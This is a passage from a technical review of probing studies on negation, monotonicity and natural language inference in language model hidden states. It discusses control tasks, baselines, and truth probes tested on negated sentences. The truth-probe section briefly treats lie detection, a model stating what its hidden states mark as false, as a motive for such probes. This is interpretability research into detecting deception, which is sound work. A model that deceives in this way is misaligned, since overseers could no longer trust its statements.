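| John visited Rome | John did not visit Rome | +1 | −1 | −1 | false |
| John did not visit Rome | John visited Rome | −1 | +1 | −1 | false |
| John did not visit Rome | John did not visit Rome | −1 | −1 | +1 | true |

If a hidden state has just two coordinates, (*p*, *q*), a probe with weights (1, 0) reads *p* perfectly, and one with weights (0, 1) reads *q*. No linear probe can read their product, for the same reason that none could separate entailment from neutral in MoNLI. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right. For instance, the rule "true if *p* + *q* − 1 is positive" is wrong only in the last row.

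If the four cases are equally common, a probe for the product therefore has to beat 75%, not 50%, before its accuracy is evidence of a combined feature. One reader of the LessWrong post tried a similar test on another model, using the exclusive or (XOR) of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present and is equivalent to a product of signs. Probes got over 90% on each feature separately but at most 75% on the XOR, so the test gave no evidence of a combined feature.

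Now add a third coordinate containing *p* × *q*. The weights (0, 0, 1) read it off perfectly. Something has to put the value there, and the computation must be nonlinear, but it can be very small:

*p* × *q* = ReLU(*p* + *q*) + ReLU(−*p* − *q*) − 1

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the polarities agree, one of the two terms is 2 and the other is 0, so the total after subtracting 1 is 1; when they disagree, both terms are 0 and the total is −1. Two units in a feed-forward network are enough to compute this product. If a linear probe can read the product, this suggests that the model has performed such a step, though the step may serve no purpose.

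The post's author put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements with and without "not", and found that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model from Meta, could detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. There is no obvious reason for a model to represent this. One commenter suggested interference: if the same attention heads and neurons help to encode both features, each feature's vector will change slightly when the other is present, and a probe can detect the change. Another pointed out that a model may capture the effect of negation by combining other features with the presence of "not". After the author shuffled the model's weights, the probe no longer beat the 75% baseline, so the combination depends on what the model learned in training, but it is still unclear whether it is useful to the model or a side effect.

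### A constant shift or an operator

A probe that separates "Y" from "not Y" also leaves open what negation does to the hidden state. There are two simple possibilities:

- constant shift: *h*(not Y) = *h*(Y) + *n*
- operator: *h*(not Y) = *N* *h*(Y)

In the first, "not" adds the same vector *n* to every phrase. Other word relations sometimes work this way. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". In the second, *N* is a matrix, so the change depends on the phrase. The paper also describes relations of this form, such as a matrix for "plays" that turns the vector for "Jimi Hendrix" into the one for "the guitar".

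Double negation distinguishes adding a fixed shift from multiplying by −1. If one coordinate holds the polarity, a shift of −2 correctly changes +1 to −1, but a second shift gives −3. Multiplying the coordinate by −1 twice changes +1 to −1 and then back to +1, which is the correct result in logic.

The content of the phrase is a bigger problem for the constant shift. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" each make "Italy" more likely, and a model can add up their effects. Zhou and colleagues argue that this can't work for "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". "Not" doesn't make any particular animal more likely, and "amphibian" makes frogs more likely, so adding their effects doesn't lead to "mammal". *Compositionality & Semantic Probes*, a set of online notes, makes a similar point about adjectives: "red" can add a property to "car", but "fake"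 has to remove the defining properties of "gun".

A model could still use a constant shift in its early layers to mark a phrase as negated, and work out the consequences later. A polarity probe would succeed with this shift, but also with an operator if its changes share some direction. A more informative test is to fit both formulas to pairs of hidden states and compare how well they predict *h*(not Y) for phrases outside the training set. The test needs new phrases because the matrix is far more flexible than the shift. With 768 numbers per hidden state, as in the smaller BERT, the shift has 768 adjustable values and the matrix has 589,824.

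### Control tasks

A probe can also do well because it has memorized its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this is possible. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe has to label each word as a noun, verb and so on, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can only learn such tags word by word. Probe selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are the results in percent for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

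| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags, but it learns the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With the linear probe, ELMo's second layer had a slightly lower accuracy than the first, at 96.6%, but a higher selectivity, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer get some of their accuracy from recognizing individual words, which is easier in that layer.

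The method assumes that the representation can't already contain random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its probe scored 74.48% on randomly assigned tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones, though other tests had suggested that the probe learned very little. Hidden states encode which word they belong to, so part of a score on random tags may come from the model.

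Control tasks are not straightforward to apply to negation. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the field, notes that they suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to construct them for properties of sentences. A common substitute is to shuffle the labels across sentences. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) does this, and divides the difference between real and control accuracy by the control accuracy. But a probe that only detects the word "not" would get 100% on the real labels and about 50% on shuffled ones, which is the largest difference possible with two balanced labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but for negation this is true only if the target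 property is the presence of a word.

A better control preserves the shortcut and randomizes everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help it answer correctly when inserted into another run. Earlier states tend to help more often, so a probe might succeed by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. A similar control for negation would give each marker a random label, say A for "not" and "nobody" and B for "never" and "no". If a probe learns these labels as easily as it learns polarity, its polarity score could come entirely from recognizing markers.

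### Description length

Selectivity depends heavily on the size and training of the probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, train again on everything sent so far, and continue. The total cost is

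*L* = *n*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(labels in a block | hidden states, probe trained on the earlier blocks)

where *n*₁ is the size of the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels, and the sum covers the remaining blocks. With two labels, a probe that can only guess costs 1 bit per label. One that gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.015 bits. A regularity that the probe can learn from a few examples therefore leads to a short code, while labels that have to be memorized lead to a long one.

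Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large nonlinear probe. On ELMo's input layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). Description length was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits), as expected. They tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was misleading for eight of them and description length for none.

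Description length doesn't solve the problem of the word "not", though, because a probe can learn to detect a single word from very few examples. Labels that only mark whether the word is present would therefore have one of the shortest codes.

### Baselines for the model

Researchers also vary what the probe receives, for example by replacing the trained model with an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors, almost as high as on ELMo's own layers. The selectivity was only 20.6, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognizing words than it did with ELMo's layers. An untrained transformer would also be a demanding baseline for negation. Its attention mixes the vectors of earlier tokens into later ones roughly at random, so a trace of "not" can spread through the sentence without any training.

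A word-level baseline goes further and removes the model's use of context. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, compare the information that a hidden state *R* gives about a label *T* with the information left after a function *c* reduces the hidden state to a fixed vector for its word:

gain = *I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*))

*I* stands for mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing the other. For parts of speech, the estimated mutual information was higher for BERT than for fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, in only five of eleven languages. Most words have the same part of speech in almost all their uses, so the context adds little.

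For negation, this baseline can mislead. The word "amphibian" alone gives no information about whether "not" came before it, so just copying "not" into the hidden state at that token would produce a large gain. That gain would show that attention had moved information, but not that the model had combined it with anything. A fairer baseline gives the probe all the words of the sentence without their order. If that baseline does as well as the hidden states, the test sentences can't show that the hidden states encode more than the presence of a word.

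Studies that look for a subspace rather than a single direction compare it with random subspaces that have the same number of dimensions, because a large enough subspace will contain some of almost any feature. On average, a random subspace with *k* of *d* dimensions contains *k*/*d* of a vector's squared length, so 64 dimensions out of 4,096 contain about 1.6%. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares each learned subspace with five random ones, and Doan and colleagues test whether disrupting the learned subspace does more damage than disrupting a random one.

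This comparison is easy to pass because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and nearly any subspace fitted to data will include some of the important ones. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) adds a stricter comparison between its subspace and the leading principal components, the directions in which the hidden states vary most.

### Holding out words, markers and constructions

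The interpretation of a probe's test score depends on what was left out of the training sentences. Doan and colleagues use 700 events (combinations of subject, verb and object) for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. No test event appears in training, even as a distractor, but individual names and verbs can appear in both sets because the split is by whole event. Holding out the verbs as well would test whether the encoding of negation is independent of the words it applies to.

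To test whether a probe generalizes, researchers can hold out some negation markers, for example by training on "not" and testing on "never" and "nobody". A harder test is to hold out constructions, for example by training on simple main clauses and testing on relative clauses or sentences with two negations. Failure on these tests is difficult to interpret because the new sentences may also differ in ways unrelated to negation.

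A toy example shows one way a probe can fail on new kinds of sentences. Suppose a hidden state has the coordinates *a*, *b* and *a* × *b*, and a researcher trains a probe for *a* on sentences in which *b* is always +1. In these sentences, *a* and *a* × *b* are identical, so logistic regression gives them equal weight, and the score is *a* + *a* × *b*. When *b* is −1, the two terms cancel and the probe can only guess, although the hidden state still contains *a*. If the product is encoded more weakly, as *ε* × *a* × *b*, the score when *b* is −1 becomes *a*(1 − *ε*²), so the probe is still correct but less confident. In practice, probes often do work on new kinds of sentences, so products are probably encoded more weakly than the basic features. The safest solution is to vary *b* during training, for instance by including both affirmative and negated sentences when training a probe for a property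 other than negation.

### The word "not" and the contradiction label

None of these controls is enough if polarity always occurs with a simpler feature in the data. For negation, the two main confounds are the marker and the answer.

The marker confound arises when every negated sentence contains "not" and no affirmative sentence does. Adding more sentences of the same type doesn't help. One solution is to include "not" in both groups and vary what it applies to. "The dog that did not bark ran away" and "The dog that barked did not run away" both contain "did not", but only the second has a negated main clause. If a probe for main-clause polarity can tell such sentences apart, it is detecting more than the presence of "not". It might still be using the distance between "not" and the end of the sentence, so the position of "not" should vary too. ScoNe-NLI's sentences with irrelevant negations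 would be suitable for the same reason.

The label confound arises when negation predicts the answer to the task, as it does in SNLI and MNLI. A probe trained to detect negation may then instead detect that the model is about to answer "contradiction". Using all four combinations of polarities equally often prevents either polarity alone from predicting the answer.

But in that design the product of the polarities is also the answer, so a probe that recovers *p* × *q* might be reading the comparison between the two sentences or only the word "true" or "false" that the model is about to produce. Doan and colleagues' mismatched events help separate these possibilities. "John did not visit Rome" and "John visited Oslo" have opposite polarities, but the correct answer is that the claim cannot be determined. If a probe can recover the product there too, it isn't just reading the answer. Failure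 to recover it wouldn't be evidence against composition, because a model doesn't need to compare polarities when the events are different.

Another solution is to change the question. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment* compares prompts that ask whether something is correct with prompts that ask whether it is incorrect. "Yes" to the first question expresses the same judgment as "No" to the second. To estimate a subspace that reflects the wording and not the judgment, the paper uses only the pairs in which the model's judgment stayed the same (44% to 74% of pairs, depending on the model). Differences within these pairs can't be due to the judgment.

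### Should probes be simple?

Researchers disagree about whether a probe should be linear. Hewitt and Liang recommend probes with high selectivity, which were mostly linear in their experiments. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. If the goal is to measure how much information the hidden states contain about a property, a weak probe will underestimate it.

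Different sentences practically never produce identical hidden states, so in principle one could recover a sentence from its hidden states. The hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence does. With a perfect probe, we would learn about the language and nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence of their argument and suggest that researchers should try to define how easy information is to extract, but they do not attempt a definition themselves.

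The two groups also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang found that their nonlinear probe often labeled the "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe made this mistake less often. They suspect that the nonlinear probe detected the final "-s" and the proper name separately and combined them itself. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the nonlinear probe made fewer errors overall, so it is less likely to mislead. They also see no reason to penalize memorization, which is part of knowing a language.

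On composition, Hewitt and Liang have the better argument. A probe with two hidden units can compute *p* × *q* from the separate polarities, using the formula above, but a linear probe can't. The larger probe's success would show that both polarities are present, which a linear probe could also show, but not whether the model ever combined them.

A linear probe learned 71.2% of Hewitt and Liang's random tags, and Leask and Al Moubayed warn that linear probes can exploit spurious correlations even though they seem simple. Linear probes can also miss information. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe scored 92.3% and a simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0%. If a linear probe fails to find a negated meaning, the model may still encode it in another form.

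### From readable to used

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that information is available. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who built training sets in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still recover the property from models trained on these sets.

Belinkov also reports mixed results from experiments that change the hidden states. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's hidden states while it ran, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from hidden states, and found that removing an easily read property could do little harm to the model's predictions. Researchers can't tell from probing accuracy which case applies to negation, so they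 have to remove or swap the information and see whether the model's answer changes.

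## What probes find about negation and monotonicity

Probes detect "not" easily, even from words some distance away, but showing that they detect its scope is much harder. Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for both in BERT and RoBERTa. They collected 80,000 English sentences, half of them with exactly one "not", and picked a random word from each, excluding "not" itself and auxiliaries like "did". They trained a small nonlinear network to tell from that word's hidden state whether the sentence contained "not". The probes got 72% to 77% of new sentences right, depending on the model.

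To look for scope, Kletz and colleagues compared words inside and outside the scope of "not" at the same distance from it. In "I see I don't know anyone here, I must leave", the word "here" is inside the scope and "must" is outside. The probes did better on words inside the scope, but only by about 3 percentage points. The researchers then trained similar probes to detect ordinary words. In RoBERTa-large, being in the same clause improved detection by 4.7 points for "house" and 5.5 points for "often", while being in scope improved it by only 2.6 points for "not". The figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the probes detect clause boundaries rather than scope. A better test would use sentences in which scope and clause boundaries can differ, such as "Kim did not go to the party because Bob was there", where the negation may or may not cover the second clause.

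In a second experiment, the researchers tested for a grammatical effect of negation. They blanked out a word like "any" or "some" and trained probes on another word in the sentence to predict which type was missing. Accuracy was again higher inside the scope of "not", by 1.4 to 8.7 points depending on the model. This may not be separate evidence, because a probe that detects a trace of "not" can predict "any" from that trace alone.

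### One code for different downward contexts

"Any" and "ever" normally need a downward context, which "not" and many other expressions can create. In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) asked whether a language model represents all these contexts in the same way. They trained five LSTMs, an older type of model that reads a sentence word by word and updates its hidden state after each one, on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. Their test sentences covered nine constructions, each with a downward version and a nearly identical upward version. A linear probe used the hidden state just before a word like "any" to predict which version the sentence was.

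The probe was right 97% of the time when all nine constructions were in both the training and the test data. This is limited evidence of a shared representation, since a linear probe can add up separate cues for "rarely", "if", "no" and so on. Jumelet and colleagues therefore also trained the probe on eight constructions and tested it on the ninth. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the held-out construction. The last column is for models trained without words like "any".

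| Held-out construction | Downward and upward version | Normal models | Models without "any" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | "No teacher says …" / "Some teacher says …" | 97 | 94 |
| "only" | "Only the boys had …" / "Even the boys had …" | 94 | 95 |
| adverbs | "A lady rarely …" / "A lady sometimes …" | 93 | 88 |
| embedded questions | "The patients wonder whether …" / "The patients say that …" | 93 | 89 |
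| "not" | "The dancer was not saying …" / "The dancer was really saying …" | 91 | 86 |
| conditionals | "If the dancers see …" / "While the dancers see …" | 81 | 89 |
| simple questions | "Did the boy …" / "The boy did …" | 80 | 78 |
| "every" | "Every senator who had …" / "Some senator who had …" | 78 | 77 |
| superlatives | "… the oldest dish that …" / "… the old dish that …" | 66 | 57 |

The probe can't have produced these results by memorizing a list of markers, because it had no labeled examples of the marker it was tested on. Some of the transfer could still come from similarity between words, since "no" and "rarely" resemble "not" in meaning and a probe for negative words in general would do well on them. The 78% on "every" is more informative because "every" isn't a negative word and the score is well above chance.

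But training on the other pairs helped the probe with that construction. "Some" is the upward counterpart of both "every" and "no", so even with "every" held out, the probe learned that "some" goes with upward contexts. If it classified all the "some" sentences correctly, an overall score of 78% means it classified only 56% of the "every" sentences correctly. The test also covers only the first argument of "every", so a probe that labeled everything after the word "downward" would pass, even though the context becomes upward at the main verb.

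The probe reads the hidden state just before "any" or "ever", so it might only detect that the model expects such a word. To test this, Jumelet and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 40 such expressions from the training text and trained new models. The probe for all nine constructions still scored 95%, and most of the transfer remained. So the models don't need these words to develop a common code, though they might still learn it from other words that depend on polarity, such as "some" and "already", which often sound odd under negation.

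It is also doubtful that the code represents monotonicity. The probe classified embedded questions as downward, matching their labels with 93% accuracy, but embedded questions aren't downward. If the patients wonder whether the lady admires a singer, it doesn't follow that they wonder whether she admires an opera singer. The labels mark where English allows "any". The property these contexts share could be that the speaker doesn't assert what the clause describes, which is true of negated clauses, conditionals and questions. Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether the models learn the inferences that such contexts allow or only some other property they have in common.

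They did find a close connection between the probe and the models' predictions. In these models, the score of each possible next word *v* is

score(*v*) = *u*ᵥ · *h* + *b*ᵥ

where *h* is the hidden state, *u*ᵥ is a vector of weights for the word and *b*ᵥ is a constant. Moving *h* in the direction of *u*ᵥ makes the word more likely. Jumelet and colleagues ranked all 50,000 words in the vocabulary by how closely *u*ᵥ pointed in the same direction as the probe's weights. The median rank of eleven words such as "any" and "ever" was 9, whereas chance would give about 25,000. For a probe trained only on the "every" sentences and their counterparts, the median was 206. The direction that separates the contexts is therefore close to the one that makes "any" more likely.

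In a last experiment, the researchers removed words like "any" from the training text only where they followed a particular construction. Models trained without such examples for "every" still gave "ever" a higher probability in the "every" sentence than in its "some" counterpart in 69% of pairs, compared with 79% for models trained normally. The models must have learned this from other constructions, which is good evidence for a shared grammatical category, at least in small recurrent models.

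### Networks that invert polarity

A shared code for polarity could be a constant shift or the effect of an operator. Zhou and colleagues reported a single direction that roughly separates negated from affirmative phrases in Llama-3.1-8B, which is compatible with both. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2025), in *Polarity inversion operators in PLM*, looked for an operator in the larger version of BERT. They recorded the verb's hidden state in each sentence of about 15,000 pairs like "Sam will buy a new car" and "Sam will not buy a new car". They then trained two networks outside BERT. The Negator learned to turn the affirmative hidden state into the negated one, and the Affirmator learned the reverse. Each had four hidden layers and was trained to minimize the mean squared difference between its output and the real hidden state. The test pairs contained only verbs that did not occur in the training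 pairs.

The networks did poorly by that measure. The mean squared difference between the Negator's output and the real negated state was 0.13, but the difference between the affirmative and negated states was only 0.02. Returning the input unchanged would therefore have given about a sixth of the error. Negation changes the verb's hidden state only slightly, and the Negator has to reconstruct all 1,024 numbers for an unfamiliar verb. A network that learned only the change to add to the input would probably do better.

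Kletz and colleagues also passed the networks' outputs through BERT's final prediction step. In 82% to 84% of cases, the most likely word matched the one predicted from the real hidden state. But BERT's input includes the verb, so the most likely word is probably the verb itself in most cases, whether or not the sentence is negated. The match therefore mainly shows that the networks preserved the verb's identity.

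A separate nonlinear probe gives better evidence that the Negator and Affirmator changed the polarity. It identified the polarity of real hidden states with about 96% accuracy, and it classified 99.9% of the Negator's outputs as negated and 99.9% of the Affirmator's as affirmative. BERT thus encodes polarity in a form that an outside network can change, even for verbs that network wasn't trained on.

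But each network sets the polarity to a fixed value instead of reversing it, unlike logical negation, which cancels when applied twice. When the Negator received a hidden state that was already negated, the probe classified the output as negated in 99.9% of cases. Likewise, the Affirmator left 99.8% of affirmative states affirmative. A constant shift would produce similar results in this test. Kletz and colleagues describe the Negator and the Affirmator as undoing each other, which would also be true of any two networks that set opposite fixed polarities.

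They conclude that BERT's representation of negation is not fully compositional. The experiment doesn't really support this, because the result follows from how they trained the networks. The Negator was trained only to turn affirmative inputs into negated outputs, so nothing in its training required it to learn to turn negated inputs into affirmative ones. Training one network in both directions wouldn't settle the question either. That network would probably learn to reverse polarity, but a nonlinear network can learn to reverse any feature it can detect. Examining the hidden states that BERT itself computes for sentences with two negations would be more informative.

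The Negator also changes more than polarity. Kletz and colleagues trained a version for blanks and applied it to sentences like "A beagle is not a type of …", where BERT wrongly predicts "dog" with a probability of 0.83. One application lowered this to 0.72. After five applications, BERT's top prediction was "person", and for "Birds cannot …" it was "property", which is ungrammatical. In one set of sentences, the share for which BERT gave the same answer with and without "not" fell from 43% to 10%. This looks like a large improvement, but the measure doesn't show whether the new answers make sense.

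### Reading off the inference label

The studies discussed so far probe for negation or its grammatical effects. *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University (Ramos Fernandez, 2026), instead probes for the result of the inference. It uses SICK, a natural language inference dataset with 9,840 sentence pairs, in English, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese. The two models are Olmo 3 7B Instruct, trained almost entirely on English, and the smaller, multilingual Tiny Aya Global. Ramos Fernandez asked each model to label every pair and saved the hidden state of the prompt's last token at every layer, then trained a separate linear probe for each layer and language to predict the correct label from about 4,400 pairs.

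The scores below are F1, averaged over the three labels, for the models' own answers and for probes on the last layer:

| | English | Spanish | Dutch | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, answers | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Olmo, probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Aya, answers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Aya, probe | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The probes scored higher than the models' own answers in every case. The gap was largest for Olmo in Japanese, where always answering "neutral" would have scored 0.26. Ramos Fernandez concludes that the models encode entailment more reliably than they express it, but notes that a probe has an easier task than a model that must produce the right word. A probe can use thousands of labeled examples to learn where the annotators drew the line between entailment and neutral, and it can correct for a model's overuse of one label. Olmo gave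 a recognizable label for all but 125 of the 4,906 Japanese test pairs, so formatting errors don't explain its low score. But it may have used the wrong Japanese words for the labels, which a probe would avoid by learning the right assignment.

The thesis includes a control task that assigns each noun a random label and gives every sentence pair the label of its first noun, so all pairs that start with "woman" might be labeled neutral. In the early layers, probes did better on these labels than on the real ones, with a selectivity of about −0.2 in Olmo. Selectivity turned positive around layers 10 to 12 in both models. In Olmo's last layer it was 0.26 for English and 0.14 for Japanese. In Aya's later layers it was about 0.15 for all four languages. A different linear probe, based on the average hidden state for each label, gave similar results.

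So the label becomes readable in the middle of the network. Memorized nouns can't explain this, but shortcuts in the dataset still can. In the English pairs, the two sentences share on average 36% of their words when the label is neutral, 61% when it is entailment and 66% when it is contradiction. As in SNLI and MNLI, negation words are also a strong sign of contradiction. A probe could therefore choose "neutral" when the overlap is low, "contradiction" when it is high and there is a negation, and "entailment" otherwise. Measuring overlap requires the model to compare the two sentences, but not to apply the negation to anything. The random noun labels don't preserve either shortcut, so the control can't detect whether a probe uses them, as Ramos Fernandez acknowledges. Testing the same probes on ScoNe-NLI would help, because word overlap is always high there and negation alone doesn't reveal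 the label.

The comparison between languages is some evidence of a more abstract code. Probes trained separately on English, Spanish and Dutch had similar weights, with cosine similarities of 0.7 to 0.8 in the middle layers and about 0.6 when one of the languages was Japanese. In Olmo, the similarity between control probes stayed below 0.2. So the English probe can't depend entirely on the word "not". But a general signal for negation in any language, combined with word overlap, would also produce similar weights. Ramos Fernandez adds that the datasets are translations of one another, so the probes may be similar because the models represent the meanings of the sentences similarly, independently of any inference.

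### The missing quantifier probes

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to train a probe to distinguish "every", "some" and "no" in a language model's hidden states. The closest is *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026), which examines a subspace learned from logical proofs in Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the subspace's directions respond mainly to "quantifiers or negation", which the paper groups into one category. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) looks for subspaces for logical inference as a whole. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) studies syllogisms with "all", "no" and "some" by switching off parts of the model, but doesn't probe for the quantifiers. Probes on models trained for NLI have mostly targeted monotonicity and word relations.

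*Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) describes an experiment by Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik on how easily networks learn quantifiers. The networks learned made-up words for meanings such as "at least 4", "at most 3" and "at least 6 or at most 2". Given a description of a situation, the network had to classify whether the quantifier was true of it. This can show which meanings are easier to learn, but not what a model trained on text represents when it processes "every".

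Telling quantifiers apart would be trivial, so a useful probe would look for their effect on other words. "Every" and "not every" suit this test because "every" is downward in its first argument and upward in its second, while "not every" is the reverse. The direction depends on the combination of quantifier and argument position, like the product of polarities in Doan and colleagues' task. If a linear probe scored well above 75% on new nouns and verbs, with all four combinations equally common, the model must have combined the quantifier with the position. The experiment needs only ordinary sentences and a linear probe, so the lack of results is due more to a lack of attention than to any technical obstacle.

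### How far the results meet the five criteria

Studies have firmly established that probes can detect negation in both small and large models, but the evidence that they can detect its scope is weak. Kletz and colleagues found that probes did better inside the scope of "not", but the advantage was no larger than the effect of clause boundaries on most of the ordinary words they tried. Jumelet and colleagues' sentence pairs can't test scope because they differ in which marker they contain, not in what the marker applies to.

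Among the criteria that go beyond detection, generality has the best support. BERT's code for polarity extends to new verbs, and the LSTMs' code extends to new markers and constructions. The support is weakest for "every", where a code for monotonicity would differ most clearly from a code for negative words.

The Leiden probes come closest to meeting the result criterion because they recover the inference label, but the shortcuts in SICK could explain much of their success.

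Jumelet and colleagues' probe aligns with the model's output weights for "any", which is the only evidence in these studies that a model's output depends on the encoding a probe found. But this evidence concerns grammar, so a model can use the encoding to determine whether "ever" may come next without using it to infer what the sentence entails.

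## Truth probes tested on negated sentences

Some researchers train truth probes, which use a model's hidden state at the end of a sentence such as "Paris is in France" to classify the sentence as true or false. One motive is lie detection, since a model might output a statement that its hidden states represent as false.

Negation is a simple test of such a probe, because inserting "not" turns a true statement into a false one and should reverse the score. If the probe has learned only how closely "Paris" and "France" are associated, it will give "Paris is not in France" the same score as "Paris is in France" and be wrong about most negated sentences, not just half of them. Truth probes are also relevant to the result criterion, since the truth value of a negated sentence is the result of applying "not" to the statement it negates.

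### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues built the reversal into the training of the probe. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs no truth labels. It uses pairs of texts that cannot both be true, such as a statement followed by "Yes" and the same statement followed by "No", or a statement and its negation. The probe assigns the two texts probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, give the loss for one pair as

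loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small if at least one of them is near 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while constant answers of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. A probe that detects the association between "Paris" and "France" might give 0.9 to both a statement and its negation, for a loss of 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. Training on such pairs therefore penalizes the mistake described above.

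But a probe that outputs 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it has a loss of zero. To prevent this, CCS subtracts each group's average hidden state from that group, so that the two groups no longer differ on average. This doesn't remove features that combine negation with something else. Suppose half of the pairs are about European cities. A probe could output 1 for affirmative sentences about Europe and negated sentences about other places, and 0 for the rest. Its loss would also be zero, and its average output would be the same in both groups. Truth is also such a combination, of negation and whether the city really is in the country. The loss is low for any of these combinations, so CCS can't use it to identify the one that corresponds to truth.

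If the pairs differ only in "Yes" and "No", the loss doesn't constrain how the probe treats a "not" inside the statement. Sadiekh and colleagues tested this kind of CCS on 16 models with pairs of harmful and harmless statements, some of which differed only by a negation. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores fell in the models whose readings had been consistent, so the probes in those models depended on the word "not" itself rather than just on the presence of an extra word. But the statements were mostly about stereotypes, so the probes may have tracked how acceptable a claim was rather than whether it was true.

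### Probes that read "not" backward

The best-known failure involves probes trained with labels. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reconstructed Azaria and Mitchell's method of training small nonlinear networks on hidden states from true and false statements. They applied it to LLaMA-30B and tested the probes on topics absent from the training data. Depending on the layer, the probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of affirmative statements about scientific facts but only 37% to 41% of negated ones. For statements about companies, accuracy was 72% to 77% on affirmative statements and 43% to 56% on negated ones.

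They then trained new probes on every affirmative dataset plus 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%, although the affirmative versions of these facts were now in the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. This is a fair conclusion about the probes, but the results don't show that the model lacked a better representation of truth, especially since negated sentences made up only about 3% of the enlarged training set.

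Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, examined what the failing probes might be detecting. They fed simple statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers to LLaMA-2 models and recorded the hidden state at the final period. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for negated sentences about cities was opposite to the direction for affirmative ones. The two directions were at right angles in somewhat later layers and aligned in layers after that. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the hidden states represent both truth and something like "close association", which correlates positively with truth in affirmative sentences and negatively in negated ones.

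They also checked whether the probes were only detecting probable text. The correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for affirmative sentences about cities. It was −0.63 for negated ones, because the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on datasets with such a negative correlation. Adding negated sentences about cities to the training data of truth probes made them more accurate on other datasets, mainly on negated sentences about Spanish words.

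Finally, Marks and Tegmark tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. While the model judged a statement about a Spanish word, they shifted its hidden states along a probe's direction. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labeled a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as a true one, or the reverse. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

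| Direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
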